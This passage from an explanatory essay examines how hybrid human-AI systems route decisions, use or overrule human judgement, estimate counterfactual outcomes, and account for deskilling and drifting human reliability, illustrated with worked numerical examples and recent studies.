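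The human with q = 0.2 is wrong so often that her answers are as informative as those of the human with q = 0.8. A router given both risks would never send her a case, but a policy that reverses her answers makes her worth asking whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.2.

### What asking adds to routing

With two possible actions, a policy that receives the human's answer can apply one of four fixed rules to each record: always take action 1, always take action 0, follow the human, or do the opposite of what the human says. A router can already match the first two by leaving the case to the AI, and the third by handing it to the human. Asking the human therefore improves on a perfect router only for records where the fourth rule is best.

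Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call a policy that uses the human's choice a super-policy. They prove that it does at least as well as both the human and the best ordinary policy. They also state that, with two actions, it beats both only if reversing the human's choice is best for some records. This claim is true of a single record but not of a whole population. A policy can beat both overall by following the human's choice on some records and ignoring it on others, which is what a router does.

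The paper's toy example, with one recorded and one hidden feature, shows how much of the gain routing can capture. In one version, the human responds perfectly to the hidden feature but ignores the recorded one, so they are always right on half the records and always wrong on the other half. The human averages 0.6, the best AI policy 0.4 and the super-policy 1.0 (higher is better). By the published formula, a router that sent the human only the records they get right would average 0.88. The super-policy gains the remaining 0.12 by reversing the human's decisions on the other half.

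Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fictional casino where gamblers always do better to reverse their first inclination. Each gambler chooses between two slot machines, one of which blinks. Drunk gamblers prefer the blinking machine and sober ones prefer the other. The casino detects who is drunk and sets the odds against whichever machine the gambler is inclined to play. For sober gamblers, that machine pays out 10 per cent of the time and the other would pay out 50 per cent of the time. For drunk gamblers, the rates are 20 and 40 per cent.

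Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time. State inspectors assign people to machines at random and measure a 30 per cent win rate on both, which meets the legal minimum. Standard learning algorithms find no difference between the two machines and also stay at 30 per cent. A gambler who noticed which machine he was about to play and chose the other would win 45 per cent of the time, even without knowing why.

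Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy using the human's intended action is never worse than the best policy without it. A system that discards human input gains autonomy but may perform worse. This trade-off remains after training, because even a perfectly learned rule for the casino uses each gambler's inclination to pick a machine, and the human still has to supply that information. Their framework also includes a planning method for systems that can use human input only a limited number of times.

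Even when a person decides badly, doing the opposite may not be the best rule. For the mid-Atlantic bail court, the estimates implied misconduct rates of about 16 per cent among released defendants and 9 per cent among jailed defendants, had they been released. Reversing the judges' decisions would mean jailing the 16 per cent group and releasing the 9 per cent group, which is best only if jail is worthwhile at a risk of 16 per cent but not at 9 per cent. If jail isn't worthwhile at 16 per cent either, the better rule is to release both groups, which doesn't require asking the judge.

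Asking the human can add more when there are more than two actions. Suppose a physician chooses between no blood thinner, a low dose and a full dose, and picks each for a third of the patients with the same record. The table gives the average losses.

| Physician would choose | No drug | Low dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Low dose | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Full dose | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

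Her own risk is 0.05, and the best AI policy, which gives everyone the full dose, has a risk of 0.06. A policy that follows her answer except when she says "low dose", and then gives the full dose, has a risk of about 0.043. It does better because she recognises the patients who should have no drug but is too cautious with some of the others. If each consultation adds 0.01 to the risk, letting her decide only matches the AI alone at 0.06, while using her answer in this policy is still better, at about 0.053.

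### Learning the outcome of the action nobody intended

Designers of such a policy must know how each action turns out for each answer, including actions the human didn't intend. Past data contain only the outcomes of the actions people chose. An ordinary randomised trial records outcomes for every treatment, but not which treatment the physician would have chosen for each patient.

As with the two clinics described earlier, records alone can't show whether reversing the human's choices would help. When both actions seldom work, someone who chose by tossing a coin could leave the same records as the human with q = 0.2, but reversing the coin tosses wouldn't help.

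*Counterfactual randomisation* supplies the missing outcomes. The experimenter stops the human just before she acts, records her intended action, then picks the actual action at random. In the one-record example with q = 0.2, 400 instances would give about 100 for each combination of intended and actual action. Among those where she intended action 0, the average loss would be near −1.6 for action 1 and −0.2 for action 0, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.04. That is enough to show that the policy should choose action 1 when she intends action 0. A trial in which physicians record their choice before randomisation, like the one proposed above for testing routers, would produce these data.

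The timing of the interruption matters because people change their minds. Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice as the intention, so the physician must finish examining the patient before she is interrupted. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, Skalnes (2022) describes a computer in a car that senses which way the driver is turning the wheel and sometimes turns it the other way. The computer must sense the choice accurately and act before the road conditions change.

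With only two actions, designers can combine an ordinary trial with ordinary records. In the casino, half the people whom the inspectors sent to a given machine would have chosen it anyway, and the records show that such people win 15 per cent of the time. If *z* is the rate for the other half, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z

so *z* is 0.45. This works only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of people, choosing in the same way. With three actions, two groups would have chosen something else, and one equation can't give both of their averages.

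Other methods replace the experiment with assumptions. According to Wang and colleagues, Stensrud and Sarvet introduced *superoptimal regimes*, which also use the human's choice as an input, and estimated them with an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable changes which action people get but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. One example is the near-random assignment of defendants to lenient or strict judges. Stensrud and Sarvet's method covers single decisions with two actions. Wang and colleagues instead use *proximal causal inference*, which relies on recorded variables as imperfect stand-ins for the hidden information. Their method allows more actions and series of decisions, but the data can't fully confirm that the stand-ins are suitable.

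### When one decision follows another

Asking the human is harder when a patient needs a series of decisions. Suppose the car's computer can change both the turn signal and the steering. If it changes the signal, the driver may steer differently in response. Skalnes points out that the computer then observes a different steering choice from the one the driver would have made without interference.

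People may also stop giving careful answers. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that someone who can't enforce a choice has little reason to state it or even think about it. People's answers may become even less reliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times.

Their solution is an *initiation regime*, which follows the human until switching to an algorithm is expected to improve the outcome. At the switch, the algorithm can use the human's current intention as well as their earlier choices. After that, it uses new entries in the record but no further intentions. The switch can come at a different time for each patient, or never. The best such regime is at least as good as both the human alone and the best algorithm that uses only the record, because an initiation regime can be set up to match either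 one.

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the idea with a trial of treatments for chronic lower back pain in 630 patients. The trial randomly assigned patients to the drug duloxetine or a self-care programme, then three months later to exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychological therapy. It did not record what physicians would have recommended, so they consider adding observational data on 1,000 similar patients whose physicians chose the treatment. One regime they study follows the physician's first choice, then uses the patient's record and the physician's new recommendation to choose the second treatment.

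In an initiation regime, the physician's choices before the switch take effect, so she has a reason to make them carefully. But if the algorithm often takes over at the three-month visit, she may come to expect this after treating many patients and put less thought into her recommendation at that visit.

### Correcting, advising and informing the human

The casino policy reverses a choice, but a numerical answer allows finer corrections. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average and its errors have a variance of 1. Its mean squared error is then 3² + 1 = 10. If the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 4, a router that must use answers unchanged will never buy this one. Subtracting 3 degrees from the model's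 forecast lowers its mean squared error to 1, which is 3 less than the system's own, so the answer is worth buying at any price below 3.

The system must learn the correction while deciding whether to keep buying answers. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can look too expensive. If the system stops buying, it gets no more data to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the early error comes from unfinished learning, and favour buying when an expert's corrected answer could still prove good. On four test datasets, their method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged.

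This design avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it applies to forecasts. The system learns the true temperature every day, whether or not it asked for an answer, and asking doesn't change the weather. A correction to a physician's treatment choice would still need evidence about treatments the patients didn't get.

Another option is to leave the decision with the human but give them better information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both the expert and the information the expert receives before answering. The best pair has the lowest expected loss, including the fees for the expert and the information.

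For example, suppose a junior doctor errs in 20 per cent of cases without a specialist's note and 8 per cent with it, while a senior doctor errs in 15 per cent without it and 12 per cent with it. The doctors cost the same, and the note costs the equivalent of 0.05 errors. Adding the error rate and the cost of any note gives 0.13 for the junior doctor with the note and 0.15 for the senior doctor without it, which is the senior doctor's best total. The system should therefore pick the junior doctor and buy the note, even though the senior doctor is more accurate when neither has it. In the four-term rule, the note lowers the junior doctor's shortfall by more than it costs.

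More information can also make people decide worse, as when uncertain AI predictions worsened the radiologists' diagnoses. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) study when to show people extra information. They define the information's value for a case as the person's risk without it minus their risk with it. This value can be negative. If the system can show the information in only some cases, it should rank cases by this value, as a router ranks patients by net gain when the physician's time is limited.

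Estimating this value requires decisions made with and without the information. Since a person's first assessment of a case would influence their second, Giacchetta and colleagues gave each case to different people. The resulting rule is for an average person, so it may not suit a particular physician.

They also compared letting the system choose when to show information with letting participants choose, in two user studies. The system's choices improved performance on one task, but the advantage varied between tasks. Further analysis suggests that people may follow a model's prediction less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it. A system that chooses the right cases could then lose some of the benefit if people pay less attention to what it shows them.

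### When handing over the case is better

Before costs, the best policy that takes the human's answer as input can never do worse than routing. But asking takes human time, and super-policies, as Wang and colleagues define them, need a human recommendation for every case. That time is wasted whenever no answer would change the action, as with the human whose *q* is 0.6. A router can limit this waste by deciding when to ask, using the earlier comparison with s(x) in place of h(x).

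But the physician has to examine the patient before she can answer, so asking her saves little time compared with letting her decide. Asking is more attractive when people reveal their choice anyway. Wang and colleagues mention patients with Parkinson's disease who control an electrical stimulator in their brain. The setting a patient chooses reflects how they feel, and the device could combine it with recorded brain activity with almost no extra effort.

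Routing also needs less evidence than a policy that overrules people. Past outcomes show the human's risk directly, but overruling requires averages for every combination of intended and actual action, or nine averages for each record when there are three doses. If the policy wrongly reversed the human with q = 0.8, the risk would rise from −1.2 to −0.3. A router avoids this error on the cases it hands over because it leaves the human's good decisions in place.

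The human's answers may change once the policy starts to overrule them. Suppose the human with q = 0.2 notices that the system always does the opposite of what she says. If she starts saying the opposite of what she thinks, her answers become right 80 per cent of the time. The policy still reverses them, so the risk rises from −1.2 to −0.3 and stays there until the designers retrain the policy. A person who makes the final decision has no reason to misreport her judgment in this way.

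Finally, *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) notes that regulations and ethical principles can require people to remain accountable for consequential choices, even when an algorithm performs better. A physician can hardly be accountable for a treatment she advised against. If she must make the decision, a system can still select which cases she sees and what information she gets, but it can't overrule her.

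## What human judgement is worth in a hybrid system, and how use changes it

A human's *worth* to a hybrid system is how much the average risk falls when the system can route instances to her, compared with leaving every instance to the AI. A router that knows both risks sends her a record only when the net gain is positive, so her worth is

worth = Σₓ p(x) · max(0, m(x) − h(x) − C(x))

As before, p(x) is the share of instances with record *x*. Her worth can't be negative, because the router can always leave her out. However good she is, her worth is zero unless she beats the AI by more than her handling cost on at least one record.

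### Why average performance misleads

Suppose a physician's risk is 0.2 higher than the AI's on 90 per cent of instances and 0.5 lower on the other 10 per cent. Her average risk is then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13 higher than the AI's. But routing only the 10 per cent to her lowers the system's average risk by 0.05 compared with using the AI alone, or by 0.04 if each routed instance has a handling cost of 0.1.

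The AI's worth is how much it improves on a hospital where she decides everything. With no handling cost, that is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Subtracting her worth of 0.05 gives 0.13, the gap between their averages. So a hospital can use the averages to decide which of the two to keep if it can keep only one, but not to work out how much it would gain from having both.

These figures assume that the router can identify the 10 per cent. With a handling cost of 0.1, sending her a patient from that group gains 0.4, and sending her any other patient loses 0.3. If the router sends her 15 of every 100 patients and 8 of them are from the group, the gain is (8 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.011 per patient, about a quarter of the gain from perfect routing. If fewer than three in seven of the patients sent to her are from the group, the system does worse than the AI alone.

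Gao and colleagues measured gains of this kind with five people who had labelled passages from biomedical journals. A correct label earned a reward of 1. The table gives total rewards minus handling costs, so higher is better.

| Handling cost | People alone | AI alone | Router added to a finished AI | AI and router trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
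| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

At a cost of 0.1, people do worse than the AI on average, yet the jointly trained system beats the AI by 8.5. The costs imply that there were 300 test passages, so the gain is about 0.03 per passage.

The router added to a finished AI gained almost nothing, even when using people had no cost and sending them every decision would have gained 19. A hybrid system's disappointing results may therefore come from poor routing rather than poor human judgement. The jointly trained system also scored higher at a cost of 0.1 than at 0.05. The same routing would score higher at the lower cost, so this difference must come from random variation or imperfect training rather than the value of human judgement.

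In the November 2025 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that routing only a small fraction of instances to people can improve results substantially. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the whole gain comes from a tenth of the instances.

### Experiments in which people take advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The paper put the resulting 370 comparisons on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

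The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of human or AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between it and the result for choices is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

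In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. The person therefore had to judge when to trust the AI, which is close to what the router does. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and others in which people spotting fake hotel reviews were correct about 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI about 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice about 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people alone were correct 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the combination 90 per cent.

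A router that knew both risks could not produce a negative result on this scale, because it could always send every case to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The average of −0.23 is therefore good evidence against giving people advice and hoping that they use it well, but weak evidence about how much people contribute when a router chooses their cases. Real routers make mistakes, and few of these experiments bear on them directly. Only three assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

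Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually had little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

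Feedback was associated with better results, particularly when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. Combinations with both feedback and explanations scored about 0.30, compared with −0.31 for those with explanations alone. Only 24 comparisons had both, and Berger and colleagues call the finding correlational because none of the experiments varied feedback while holding the rest constant. Still, it suggests that the average of −0.23 underestimates how well people do with an AI after they have worked with it for a long time and seen the outcomes. This may not apply to physicians who prescribe blood thinners, because their feedback comes late, and Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

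### Less practice and harder cases

Working with an AI can also make people worse at doing a task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI to help find polyps. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

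The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The clinics did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors had also worked with an AI that pointed things out to them, and may have come to rely on it. A physician in a routing system never sees the AI's suggestions. Her skills would instead suffer because she sees fewer patients, so the fall may not be the same size in her case.

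Loss of practice can trap a system in a worse arrangement even if every routing decision is right when the router makes it. In the one-record example with no handling cost, suppose the human has q = 0.8 while she decides every instance, and q = 0.6 after a year of deciding none. While she is in practice, her risk is −1.2 and the AI's is −1, so the router keeps sending her every instance. But if the hospital tries the AI on every instance for a year, her risk rises to −0.9. The router then correctly leaves every instance with the AI, and the system's risk stays at −1.

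If the hospital got her back into practice, it would lose up to 0.1 per instance while she relearned and gain 0.2 per instance afterwards. If relearning took a year, the gains would make up for the loss within another six months.

Routing also changes which cases people see, which can make their skill appear to have declined when it hasn't. Suppose a physician makes mistakes with 2 per cent of easy patients and 20 per cent of difficult ones, and four in five patients are easy. Her overall error rate is 5.6 per cent. Once the AI takes the easy patients, her error rate rises to 20 per cent, although she treats each difficult patient as she did before. A hospital that compared her overall rate with last year's, or with the AI's rate on the easy patients, might take the difficult ones away from her too. It should compare results only among patients with similar records.

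The new mix can also affect her decisions. If the share of her patients with a bleeding tendency rises from one in five to half, habits that suited the old mix may lead her to miss some cases. A day of only difficult patients is more tiring, and each one takes longer, which raises C. But if she spends the time saved on easy patients on difficult ones, she gets more practice with them, so her shortfall on those records could shrink.

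### Reliability that drifts

Human reliability also changes within a day, as with the radiologists whose specificity fell during the morning. Mou and colleagues built two versions of their router for experts whose reliability varies this way. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

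In the first test, simulated experts modelled on three real annotators labelled small photographs in sessions of 50. Replacing a router that ignores time with the recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent for one annotator, from 91.5 to 93.7 for another and from 93.9 to 94.8 for the third. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

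Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist who tires over each working day. They measured the chance that the system ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. This rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for general patients and from 0.77 to 0.81 for emergency patients. They exaggerated the radiologist's drift to tell the methods apart, so a hospital should expect smaller gains.

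Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern. When the recurrent router in the photograph test got no feedback on the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. A hospital that waits a year for outcomes can still learn from old records that its physicians do worse late in the morning, but it would be slow to notice a decline that had never happened before.

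Such a router has to record how often each person is right, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use that record to monitor workers. They also point out that when the router rates the expert as less reliable, it sends more cases to the AI. Fewer people can then notice if the AI is the one making mistakes.

### Random routing

The hospital doesn't learn how well the physician would now do on the cases the AI keeps. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert recovers, and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. Feedzai (2022), a company that makes fraud-detection software, noted that people may change their behaviour in response to the assignment system itself, but that learning to defer is hard to update because it needs a human prediction for every training instance.

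The remedy is to send people a small random share of the cases that the router would otherwise leave with the AI. Suppose the hospital decides 10,000 cases a year, all with the same record as in the one-record example. The handling cost is 0.1 and the human has q = 0.6, so the router would leave every case with the AI. The hospital still sends her 200 cases at random, and each raises the risk by 0.2, for a total of 40 over the year.

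With 200 outcomes, the standard error of her average loss is about 0.06. If she has improved to q = 0.8, her risk is −1.2 instead of −0.9, a change of five standard errors, which the hospital would notice. Routing every instance to her would then lower the total risk by 1,000 a year. If she hasn't improved, the hospital has added 40 to its total loss to confirm that the current routing is right.

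The hospital can spend less by concentrating the random cases near the break-even point, where a small change in the physician's performance would change the routing decision. It must then record the probability of sending each case to her, so that it can weight the results correctly. The physician shouldn't be able to tell which cases were sent at random. If she knew that the router would normally leave a patient with the AI, she might assume that nothing was wrong and examine him less carefully.

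Routing mistakes that favour the AI are easier to discover than those that favour the human. When the naive router gives every instance to the AI, the hospital soon sees that the AI's results are worse than past records suggested, and worse than those of the human with q = 0.8. Hidden confounding doesn't distort these results, because the AI's actions don't depend on the hidden information.

The pessimistic rule makes the opposite mistake with the human whose *q* is 0.2. It keeps sending her every instance, so nobody sees how the AI would have done. To find out, the hospital would have to assign some instances to the AI at random. That is harder to justify to patients than an extra visit to a physician, even though the AI would be much better for them in this case.

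### Recording what people see

Using the system also lets a hospital find out what the hidden information is. When a physician chooses a different treatment than the AI would have, the hospital can ask her which fact made the difference. If the answer is often "bruises", it can have a nurse check for bruises and record them before routing. People don't always know why they decided as they did, so the hospital should also check that recording bruises improves the AI's decisions.

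Each useful column added to the data moves information from U to X and reduces what the human can add. In the one-record example, a human with q = 0.95 has a risk of about −1.43, against −1 for the best AI policy. After a handling cost of 0.1, she is worth about 0.33 per instance. Suppose the hospital adds the test that matches U 90 per cent of the time. When the test is positive, the AI's risk is −1.8 and hers is about −1.81, an improvement too small to cover her handling cost. When it is negative, the AI's risk is −0.9 and hers is about −1.05, so consulting her is still worthwhile. Her worth falls to about 0.02 per instance, all of it from the half of instances where the test is negative.

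This suggests treating hidden information as a list of things to start recording. On that view, a physician who keeps beating the AI on certain patients is evidence that the record omits a fact she uses. The hospital should find out what it is and record it, and once the AI has learned to use it, she can spend her time on other work. The case for this is strongest when the same fact matters for many patients. If one patient in five has visible signs of a bleeding tendency, a year's records will contain plenty of examples for the AI to learn from.

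Hidden information may instead be a lasting reason to keep people deciding. Gao and Yin stress that humans can acquire unrecorded information, and there may always be more of it to find. If 2,000 unusual circumstances each changed the treatment of one patient in 10,000, together they could affect up to one patient in five. But in 100,000 past cases, each circumstance would appear only about ten times, far too few to estimate which treatment works best. A physician may still work out what a circumstance means without having seen it before.

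Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about instances unlike any in the training data. They cite a 2019 study in which people priced quotes with unique characteristics better than an algorithm did, and they propose a filter that sends unfamiliar instances to a human. But the filter can examine only the recorded features, so it would miss a patient with an ordinary record but a very unusual home life.

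People's ability to use rare facts is also a weaker reason to route decisions to them than it was when AI policies learned only from tables of past cases. A language model trained on medical textbooks may be able to infer what an unusual circumstance implies without data on many similar patients. The remaining difficulty is getting the fact to the model. A nurse told to write down anything odd might notice it, but if only a physician thinking about the treatment would know what to look for, observing is harder to separate from deciding.

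A hospital can estimate how far each reading applies to it by tallying the reasons its physicians give. If a few reasons account for most of the cases in which the physicians beat the AI, recording the facts behind them will remove most of the physicians' advantage, but it will remove little if nearly every case has a different reason.

The formula for worth leaves out people's ability to find facts that nobody records yet. If a new drug interacts badly with a common herbal remedy, someone has to notice that patients are taking the remedy before anyone can add it to the form. The cases that the hospital routes at random could also help reveal such facts, if physicians write down what they notice about those patients.
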